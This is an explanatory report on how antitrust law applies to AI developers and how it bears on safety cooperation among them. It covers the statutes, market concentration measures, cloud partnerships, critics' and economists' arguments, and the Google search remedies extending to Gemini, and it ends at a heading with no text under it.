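# Antitrust enforcement against AI developers and cooperation on AI safety

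## What does antitrust law control, and which AI firms does it concern?

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, protects competition between businesses. Governments and courts use it against firms that have become too powerful, by blocking a merger, ordering a company to stop shutting out its rivals or, on rare occasions, breaking the company up. They also use it against rivals that agree not to compete. The textbook case is two sellers agreeing on a price, but agreements to produce less or to stay out of each other's territory harm customers in much the same way.

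A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and critics want antitrust enforcers to restrain them. Other people worry more about the harm the models might cause, and some of their proposals need those same companies to share information, delay releases or slow down together. These two goals can conflict, because antitrust lawyers teach their clients to avoid this sort of joint decision.

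### The statutes

American antitrust law rests on three federal acts. The oldest is the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. Its section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". This offence requires at least two parties, so a company that decides on its own to delay a product does not violate it. Section 2 can apply to one company acting alone. It makes it a crime to monopolize a market, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Courts have long required bad conduct as well as size, so a company that wins most of a market simply by offering a better product has not broken the law.

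Congress added the other two acts in 1914. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government can stop a deal before any harm has happened, and since 1976 companies planning large deals have had to give advance notice. The Clayton Act also restricts interlocking directorates, in which the same person makes business decisions for two competitors. The other 1914 act created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and section 5 of that act bans "unfair methods of competition". Any violation of the Sherman Act also violates section 5, as the FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws, and section 5 covers some harmful practices that the Sherman Act does not clearly forbid.

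The European rules follow the same division. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union deals with agreements between businesses, and Article 102 deals with the abuse of a dominant position. In the European Union's consolidated text (2020), Article 101 lists examples of agreements it covers, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". The Sherman Act has no such list. On a plain reading, a pact between companies to slow AI research would limit technical development. Article 102 uses similar words about a single dominant firm, and the European Commission, which enforces both articles, gives a refusal to innovate that harms consumers as an example of abuse. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has close counterparts to both articles.

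Companies cannot easily escape these laws by meeting in another country. The Sherman Act covers conduct in foreign trade if it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce inside the United States. More than 130 other competition agencies also operate around the world.

### Who can sue

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share federal antitrust enforcement and consult each other before opening an investigation. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it mostly brings them for deliberate and clear violations such as price fixing. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were larger, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The FTC can use civil tools. It can negotiate a consent order, under which a company stops a practice without admitting that it broke the law, bring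 a complaint before an administrative law judge, or in some cases go directly to federal court.

State attorneys general can also sue, both under federal law on behalf of their residents and under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private parties, such as customers and competitors, can sue if a violation has injured their business or property. According to the FTC's guide to the enforcers, private parties bring most antitrust suits, although they cannot sue under the FTC Act.

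Private suits are especially threatening because, under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Suppose an illegal agreement between AI companies raised the price of a subscription by $2 a month for 50 million subscribers over one year. The loss would be $1.2 billion and the award $3.6 billion, far above the basic criminal fine. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, triple damages and the cost of defending such suits are together often a much stronger deterrent than the criminal penalties.

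A company lawyer has reason to say no when an engineer asks whether they can discuss a safety problem with a competitor. No single official can rule out a lawsuit, because a state attorney general or a group of subscribers may sue over an agreement that the Justice Department has decided to leave alone. The company would pay any damages, while the benefits of safety work go largely to the public.

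Recent events have probably made the other plaintiffs more important. A Supreme Court decision weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* (September 2026). The states have meanwhile become more active. Federal enforcers settled a number of merger cases while state attorneys general independently took on two large media deals, Nexstar's planned purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. A friendly federal administration gives less protection to merging companies, or to a group of cooperating ones, if the states act independently.

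### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would make almost any business contract illegal, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts avoid this result by sorting agreements into two groups and applying a different test to each.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendants made the agreement, but not that it did harm. If two AI developers agreed not to sell a subscription for less than $20 a month, they could not defend themselves by showing that they had spent the extra money on safety research, or even that $20 was a fair price. Courts will sometimes condemn an agreement that did some good, but the rule spares them a long economic inquiry into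 conduct that is nearly always harmful, and businesses can easily tell what is illegal.

The rule of reason covers most other agreements. It dates from 1911, when the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, and it requires a court to weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show harm in some market. The defendants must then show a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. This process takes years and a lot of expert testimony, but it lets the defendants justify their agreement. It is hard to say whether greater public safety counts as a benefit to competition, or which of the two rules a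 court would apply to an agreement among AI developers to hold back a model.

European law has a rough parallel. Article 101 covers agreements that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect", and an authority that proves an anticompetitive object does not need to prove an anticompetitive effect. Unlike the American per se rule, however, Article 101(3) on its wording lets the parties to any agreement try to justify it, even an agreement to fix prices. They must show that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction in it is indispensable, and that it does not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Few price-fixing cartels could meet those conditions.

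### Measuring concentration

Enforcers start a merger review by measuring market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The index is 10,000 for a market with a single firm and close to zero for a market with many tiny firms. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is their sum, 3,000. If the two smallest firms merge, the new firm has a share of 30 percent. Its square is 900, compared with a total of 500 for the two separate firms, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* always raises the index by 2*ab*, which here is 2 × 20 × 10.

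The Justice Department and the FTC set the current American thresholds in their 2023 Merger Guidelines. Under *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, or if the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market and the index rises by more than 100 points. The merger in the example easily meets the first test. It just misses the second because the new firm has exactly 30 percent, but meeting one test is enough.

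These thresholds are stricter than the ones they replaced. From 2010 to 2023, the presumption began at an index of 2,500 and a rise of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The merger in the example would have been presumed illegal under those thresholds too. But a merger of two firms in a market of seven equal ones raises the index by 408 to about 1,837, which is enough for the agencies to presume it illegal now but was not before 2023. The Biden administration issued the guidelines, and the next administration's enforcers chose to keep them, according to The Global Legal Post.

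Merging firms can rebut the presumption with evidence, though they need stronger evidence the further they are above the threshold. Two other limits matter more for AI. First, the index depends on how the market is defined. A company with 40 percent of paid chatbot subscriptions may have a far smaller share of AI software as a whole. Second, the presumption applies only to mergers. If a developer grows from 10 percent of a market to 50 percent by training better models, the index rises sharply, but section 7 does not apply.

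### The AI supply chain

"The AI industry" is too broad to be a market in this sense. When somebody uses an AI app on a phone, the app may send the request to a model from OpenAI, which runs in a Microsoft data center on Nvidia chips. Each of those levels has its own firms and its own economics. (The example comes from Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, testimony to Congress by the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation.)

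Chips are the most concentrated level. Nvidia leads in designing the processors that train and run AI models. Its challengers are AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and several Chinese companies. Most of these designers depend on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make their chips. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this company has a near monopoly on making advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a nearly total one on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them.

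Cloud companies put the chips into data centers and rent out the computing power. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the smaller ones include Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon's share of the cloud market had fallen from 33 to about 30 percent by early 2025. Chilson takes this as a sign of healthy competition, and it may be one, but a 30 percent share alone adds 900 points to the concentration index. That is half the level at which American enforcers call a market highly concentrated, and Microsoft's and Google's shares add more.

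A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also compete, and the best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. This gives large developers an advantage, which chip manufacturers have to a lesser degree because they must pay to make each chip. Chilson argues that the field is still open, citing 11 developers that had GPT-4-level models in 2024. That is a substantial number, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in early 2023, so the count includes firms that had matched the previous year's leading model and might never compete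 with the leaders of 2024.

Applications have more competitors than the other parts of the AI supply chain. Chilson counted 1,812 new AI startups that investors funded in a single year, and the largest seller of generative AI services to businesses, the consulting firm Accenture, had only 7 percent of that market. Model developers also sell applications, most famously ChatGPT, so they compete with some of their own customers.

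Several companies appear at more than one level, and Google is at all of them. Cloud partnerships tie others together. In these deals, a cloud provider gives a developer money and computing power in return for equity, revenue or exclusive rights. An index of market shares at one level does not measure these links. Chilson, who also thinks that looking at each level separately misses a lot, is optimistic that if chips are scarce or expensive, the companies that need them will invest in making their own, as OpenAI reportedly planned to do. Critics of concentration see the same links as a few giants extending their control from one level to the next.

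Safety cooperation, meaning any joint action by competing developers to reduce the risks of AI, takes place mainly at the level of models. In its mildest form, one developer tells the others about an accident or near miss so that they can avoid repeating it. Some of this sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers can also exchange methods for making models behave as intended, agree on technical standards for safety tests, or pool computing power so that a smaller company can run the tests. They can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models that were already public. The most drastic form is the coordinated pause. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model fails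 a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing models of that type until they have adequate safeguards. To an antitrust lawyer, this can look very much like an output restriction, which is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or sell less than they otherwise would.

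## Why do AI Now, Lina Khan and others want to restrain the largest AI firms?

People who want tougher antitrust enforcement against AI companies are concerned about corporate power, and few of them are thinking about coordinated pauses. They argue that governments let Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple grow too large, and they expect these companies, or others that depend on them, to end up controlling AI as well.

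The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made an early version of this case in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Confronting Tech Power* it called for "bright-line rules and structural curbs" and urged reformers to abandon some popular policies that did little about power, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Now Institute Releases 2023 Landscape Report* (2023). In the institute's follow-up, *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) observed that the list of important companies had hardly changed. Start-ups such as Inflection and Stability AI had once looked like serious challengers, but by 2025 six companies mattered: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had taken money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Brennan and her colleagues also doubted that the technology worked well enough to earn a profit. That view has aged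 badly, but they said their objection to the companies' power held either way. If anything, the objection is stronger when AI works, because the companies then have more to control.

In a lecture reported in Harvard Gazette's *Shielding Americans from corporate 'tyranny'* (2025), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that concentrated private power threatens freedom much as concentrated state power does. Her economic argument, in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025), is that monopolies make occasional advances but breakthroughs come from outsiders, because a large company rarely wants to launch something that would replace its own products. Her main AI example is the Transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots. Google's researchers developed it in 2017, but Google made little use of it until some of them left for other companies.

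It is a good example, though it also shows a dominant company paying for the research behind a breakthrough. AT&T did the same at Bell Labs, which invented the transistor decades before the government broke up the company. Economists still debate how market structure affects innovation, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that is usually skeptical of tougher antitrust rules. It cites work that found companies innovate most when competition is moderate, a pattern called an inverted U. A company with no rivals may feel little pressure to innovate, while one with too many may lose the profits from an invention before it has recovered the cost of the research. Khan's argument could therefore hold for a market with one seller but not for one with six.

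In a March 2024 speech summarized by ML Strategies (2024), Khan rejected the argument, often made by large companies, that they should be protected because their country needs them to compete with China. She said Japan and Europe had protected their national champions, which then fell behind. Some Republicans agree. Gail Slater, then President Trump's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, argued that competition drives American innovation and that the United States should not copy China by backing monopolies, according to ML Strategies' *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater’s Keynote Address* (2025).

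### The cost of computing power and data

AI Now traces the problem to about 2012, when it became clear that researchers could greatly improve models just by giving existing algorithms more data and computing power. Large technology companies already had plenty of both. Newcomers now have to spend enormous sums before they sell anything. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of AI Now's 2025 report, puts the big companies' data center spending at more than $180 billion in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025.

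This shuts out rivals because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of training a model. If a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $10. A newcomer with 2 million customers would need to charge each of them $500. It has to match the larger company's price anyway, so it needs investors who will cover its losses until it grows.

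Data may work the same way. Google and Meta have emails, photos and videos that nobody else can collect. Khan told the economist Paul Krugman in July 2026 that, during her time at the FTC, some online services had begun to change their terms so that they could train models on the contents of people's inboxes and documents (Krugman 2026, *Lina Khan on AI and More*). But OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front of the field without a large email service or social network, so such private data cannot be decisive.

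The hardest test of this part of the argument came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent. Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek’s Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, took the release as proof that a competitor could overcome barriers the Biden administration had thought insurmountable. Khan took it as a warning that American companies had too little competition at home. AI Now thought it changed little, because training the best models was still very expensive and the newest reasoning methods used a lot of computing power to answer each question. It added that DeepSeek was widely believed to have relied on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, Jamison's conclusion is too strong, because distillation lets a company follow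 the leader cheaply only after someone else has paid for the stronger model.

### Control of chips and cloud

Khan's main worry is bottlenecks. In February 2024 she said the FTC was looking for chokepoints in chips, computing power, models and applications, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). A company that controls one level can use it to gain control of the next. A chip designer whose products are scarce can decide which developers get them first. A cloud company that also makes models competes with its own customers. It can charge rival developers more, serve its own models first, or study what its customers are doing and build a competing product. Khan says companies brought such concerns to the FTC, but neither she nor AI Now documents many cases of a cloud company treating an AI developer this way.

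The figures support the critics much better on chips than on cloud. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, said that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips most AI companies use, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together had two-thirds of the world's cloud market. A 90 percent share alone puts the concentration index at 8,100 or more, far above the American merger threshold of 1,800. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower, however, because the 90 percent figure leaves out the AI processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If the three cloud companies had shares of 30, 22 and 15 percent, they would contribute about 1,600 points and the many small providers would add little, so the market would be fairly concentrated but below the threshold.

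Andrew Ferguson, Khan's Republican successor as FTC chairman, also sees antitrust risks in chips and other inputs to AI. In August 2026, he considered these risks the largest and called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious," according to *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026).

Khan also makes a less convincing argument about the cloud. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, so she suspects that they have too little reason to want models that use less of it. But by AI Now's own account, more efficient models are cheaper, so people use them more. If the cost of a query halves and people make three times as many queries, total spending on computing power rises by half. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed DeepSeek's release for roughly this reason. If Nadella is right, cloud companies should want efficient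 models, and most of the conflict of interest Khan describes disappears. AI Now concludes that the cloud companies benefit either way, from high prices when computing power is scarce and from volume when it is cheap. That may be true, but then neither outcome is evidence that they have too little reason to want efficient models.

### Cloud partnerships

In a cloud partnership, part of the investor's money comes back as payment for computing power, which lets cloud companies outbid other investors. Suppose a cloud company and a venture fund each offer a developer $10 billion for the same stake, and the developer will spend $8 billion of it on computing power that costs the cloud company $5 billion to supply. With the $3 billion profit from that sale, the cloud company has in effect paid $7 billion for a stake that would cost the fund $10 billion, so it can afford to offer more. The developer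 may also find it hard to leave the cloud company later. Big technology companies supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI in 2023, according to Brennan and her colleagues.

AI Now's leading example is Microsoft and OpenAI. In mid-2025, OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services, Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and customers had to use Microsoft's cloud to build on OpenAI's models. Microsoft could also see OpenAI's intellectual property. But OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology, so each company had some leverage over the other.

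Some of these terms are now out of date. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement in October 2025, and in April 2026 they moved from exclusivity toward a deal that makes Microsoft the primary partner with a non-exclusive license, according to a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*. That weakens the complaint that Microsoft had locked OpenAI in, but it does not address the complaint about circular funding, which now extends to chips. When Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its major customers, the AI Now Institute (2025) accused companies of funding their own customers to make the market look healthier than it was.

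However, OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three leading developers partly because cloud companies paid for their computing power. Without those deals, Google might have had fewer serious rivals. Whether the partnerships reduce competition depends mostly on how much control the investors get, which their share of revenue does not measure.

### Bundling, and hiring in place of buying

If many companies can make a good model, the advantage shifts to those that already have customers. AI Now thinks this is happening. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to businesses that already use its other software, and cloud companies have automatically upgraded subscribers to new AI features and raised the price. A business already paying for one assistant has less reason to buy another from a start-up, even a somewhat better one. Google has put its Gemini models into its search engine, and a federal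 court found in 2024 that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. Khan told Krugman that Google's share of some AI markets had risen because it pushed its AI services through Search and the Chrome browser, although she gave no figures.

Platform owners can also hurt competitors in ways that customers never see. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at RemedyFest*, Khan gave the examples of charging hefty fees, demoting an app so that few users find it, and copying a start-up's idea and promoting the copy.

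The best evidence that distribution matters may be OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome when the Justice Department was asking a court to make Google sell it. Even with a product as popular as ChatGPT, OpenAI thought a browser was worth owning. But bundling can slow a better product without stopping it. ChatGPT became popular without a browser, and Chilson points out that it surprised the largest technology companies, which already had the browsers, phones and office software.

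A company can also remove a possible rival by hiring its people, which the industry calls an "acqui-hire". The start-up may still formally exist, but the staff who could have built a competing model now work for the larger company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, one of the challengers of 2023. Merger notification rules generally apply to purchases of shares or assets above a certain value, so they generally don't cover hiring. Small purchases can escape notice too. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of the 2025 report, names Nvidia's acquisitions of Deci AI and OctoAI and OpenAI's of Rockset.

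AI Now has not counted these hires or estimated how many of the start-ups would have become serious competitors. Free movement of staff also creates competitors, as Khan's example of the Transformer shows, so a broad restriction on hiring could protect the companies it was meant to weaken.

### The remedies they propose

AI Now's central proposal is structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of the supply chain. It would keep cloud companies out of the market for general-purpose AI models and make the big technology companies spin off their cloud businesses. It would also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Google could not keep both its cloud and Gemini, and Nvidia could not own a stake in OpenAI. AI Now would go further and keep model companies out of other AI markets. Read literally, that would force OpenAI to choose between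 making models and selling ChatGPT, even though the policy is meant to help challengers.

A milder approach lets a company stay at both levels but requires it to treat everybody equally. Under AI Now's version, a cloud provider could not give its own models better terms, use data from the developers it hosts to compete with them, or punish a customer for building a rival product. Model companies would have similar duties and would also have to make their models work on any cloud. Antitrust lawyers call these non-discrimination duties, and railroads and telephone companies have long had them.

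Such duties are hard to enforce, because the company still gains by favoring itself and a developer that waits three extra weeks for chips cannot easily prove why. Separation removes the motive, so there is less to police. Khan takes a middle position. She told Krugman that owning several levels can have benefits, but that it becomes a problem when a company that controls a bottleneck also enters a level that could be competitive. On that view, the case for separating Nvidia from its customers is much stronger than the case for separating OpenAI from ChatGPT. Khan also wants developers to release enough information about their models for smaller companies to build on them.

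AI Now wants regulators to restrict the largest cloud companies' partnerships with AI start-ups or review them in advance, including deals that involve cloud credits or acqui-hires. It also suggests banning investments in competing AI companies. The Justice Department initially proposed something similar in its search case against Google but later revised the proposal. The Open Markets Institute would break up existing exclusive agreements, block new ones, and make it easier for customers to move their data to another provider. Its *AI and Market Concentration* proposes regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

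The critics disagree about public computing capacity. Open Markets' 2025 report *Engineering the Cloud Commons* called for public investment in digital infrastructure. A university or start-up that could train a model on public computers would not need Microsoft or Amazon as a partner. AI Now is suspicious of spending taxpayers' money on "public-interest AI" because the benefits to technology companies are much clearer than the benefits to anyone else. AI Now has a point, since a government that builds an AI data center today will probably buy the chips from Nvidia.

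### The economists' reply

Several economists and lawyers think the critics have mistaken an unusually competitive industry for a monopoly. Chilson cites a map of the data and AI industry that listed 2,011 companies in 2024, 578 of them new since the year before. He also cites the $131.5 billion of venture capital that AI start-ups raised in 2024. He says developers often cut prices when a competitor launches a model, and quotes an estimate that the cost of training a language model had fallen from $10 million to as little as $400,000 in a few months.

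Customers benefit from the price cuts, but the cuts are weaker evidence that new firms can enter the market than Chilson suggests. The cost of staying at the front keeps rising, even as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Chilson partly concedes this when he says that companies must invest heavily to keep competing. Four companies planned to spend $300 billion on data centers in 2025, more than twice the venture capital that all AI start-ups raised in 2024. Low prices can also be a sign of market power, if a rich company sells at a loss until poorer rivals give up. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars when AI Now wrote its 2025 report. But to show that this was predatory, the critics would need evidence that the surviving companies can raise prices later, which looks difficult with so many developers selling similar models.

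The record on entry is mixed. Apart from Microsoft, the American companies that AI Now listed in mid-2025 are the same ones that lead or compete closely in late 2026. The leader changes, as Chilson says, but has always come from a small group. The clearest newcomers are Chinese, and one of the best known, Alibaba, is itself a giant cloud company. A market of six equal firms would have a concentration index of 1,667, and unequal shares would push it higher. Such a market is concentrated by the standards American enforcers use for mergers, though far less so than Nvidia's.

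Open-weight models are the economists' best evidence, since anyone can build a business on one without asking a large company's permission. Khan likes them for the same reason. Chilson expects them to turn models into a commodity, with the profits moving to computing power, private data and specialized products. AI Now makes almost the same forecast, but Chilson thinks this would spread the gains widely, while AI Now points out that large companies own the computing power and the data.

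Splitting one AI developer into two would also add costs, because both would have to pay for training runs to serve the same customers. The critics mostly want to separate levels of the supply chain, which avoids that duplication but adds a second markup. If computing power costs $10 to supply and a cloud company adds 30 percent, a separate developer pays $13, adds another 30 percent and charges $16.90. A company that owned both businesses could add 30 percent once and charge $13. Separation therefore has to create enough new competition to offset the second markup.

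The remaining disagreement is about when to act. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC now at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argues that current market shares are a poor guide in a fast-moving industry and that mistaken enforcement does particular harm there, because nobody ever sees the products it prevented. He made this argument about agreements between competitors, in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), but it applies to break-ups too. He cites comments from the International Center for Law and Economics and Mario Zúñiga's essay *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* for the view that there is no sign of an AI monopoly in the near term. Khan wanted to stop monopoly "before it becomes fully fledged", because one company can quickly come to dominate a digital market. AI Now points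 to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp as examples of what happens when enforcers wait.

Both mistakes are possible, but some remedies are easier to undo than others. A regulator can relax a non-discrimination duty that it finds harmful, but putting a cloud business back together after a forced sale would be much harder. Breaking up a company therefore requires stronger evidence than making it treat its customers equally.

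## What have competition authorities done about AI developers so far?

Competition authorities have studied AI companies closely but have ordered them to do very little. In July 2024 the top competition officials of the FTC, the Justice Department, the European Commission and the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) signed a joint statement on generative AI. It largely repeated the concerns of Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, about bottlenecks and cloud partnerships. The statement did not commit the authorities to joint action. Each would decide its own cases under its own law, and they have since taken different approaches.

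### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asking about three cloud partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers from companies for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. Its staff published what they learned a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

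According to press reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money was due to return to the investors as cloud spending. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies considered the two together, and one cloud company listed the cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a deal. According to another document, the risk was small because the cloud company could resell the computing power or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

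Some of the contracts also limited how developers could compete. One effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model to its own customers before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The developer also could not reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers, so it lost the most obvious way to win business from the cloud company. Several partnerships restricted what a developer could offer to other clouds.

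The investors had limited formal control over the developers. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives the right to advise the developer.

The cloud companies learned a great deal about the AI developers they partnered with, and all three make models of their own. One could see weekly revenue trends for its partner. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, which is distillation with permission. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In return, the developers got money, help from the cloud companies' engineers, and discounts on computing power. Some of these discounts were much larger than the advertised ones,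 although the staff could not compare them with what other big customers had negotiated privately.

This is the best public evidence for the critics' account of cloud partnerships, but it has large gaps. The staff concealed which company signed or wrote each document, so readers cannot tell whether the harshest terms applied to OpenAI or to Anthropic. The documents run only to September 2024, before Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They listed the main harms critics predict, such as a cloud company withholding computing power from its partner's rivals, as possibilities to watch.

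The commissioners voted to release the study on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Ferguson, who was about to become chairman, agreed only in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed AI's "remarkable promise" for growth and productivity. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

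### Google's search monopoly and Gemini

The American ruling with the most direct effect on an AI developer came in a lawsuit against Google. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company under section 2 of the Sherman Act in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside search results. It did this by paying Apple, phone makers and browser developers to make Google their exclusive default search engine, and those payments had reached $26 billion a year.

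*How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) points out that in 2020 there was little sign AI would matter to the outcome. By the 2025 remedies hearing, AI had become one of the main subjects. An Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing search rivals did. Mehta concluded that Google would have a motive to use the same tactics again, this time to make Gemini the default chatbot.

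His ruling of September 2025 therefore covers both. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The final judgment followed in December, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records a long argument over its wording. Google proposed looser rules for Gemini than for Search, which would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to phone makers unless their phones also came with Gemini. Its lawyers argued that this was fair because Google had no market power in chatbots, and said Microsoft did much the same with Copilot. Mehta rejected the proposal. He had seen no evidence about Copilot, and in any case he wanted to give other companies a chance to compete, which did not require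 giving Google the same terms as its competitors. He also limited Google's default contracts to one year.

Mehta could restrict Google's conduct in AI without proof that Google dominated AI, because a court that has found an illegal monopoly in one market can restrain the same kind of conduct in a neighboring one. The government wanted the judgment to cover any product that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited it to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics. But he included Google DeepMind, the Alphabet laboratory that develops Gemini, so that Alphabet could not escape the judgment by reorganizing itself.

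Google must also share some search data with rivals, including information about its index of the web and how users behave. It must sell them search results and ads too, so that they can offer a service while they develop their own results and ads. Google will also be paid for the data. AI companies can qualify for this help. A chatbot needs a search index to answer questions about recent events, and a good index is expensive to build. Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble getting certified each year.

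Mehta rejected the government's most drastic requests. Google did not have to sell Chrome, and it can still pay for default placement as long as the deal is not exclusive. To order a break-up rather than limit conduct, American courts require clearer evidence that the illegal acts, and not simply a good product, created or preserved the monopoly.

Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in October, defends the parts of the ruling about AI and again asks for a ban on payments for default status. Google argues that chatbots were outside the markets in which it broke the law. The government's best reply is that Google had itself proposed extending the limits on its contracts to AI products, so it has little ground to object to the principle. The states warned that without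 a payment ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In May 2026, Judge Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing rules, partly because rivals would not receive the data for months and nobody could yet point to any harm from sharing it, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

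American enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They failed to make Google sell Chrome or split up its advertising technology business, and the FTC lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Breaking up AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, because judges have refused to break up even companies they found had broken the law.

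### Microsoft, Nvidia and the change in Washington

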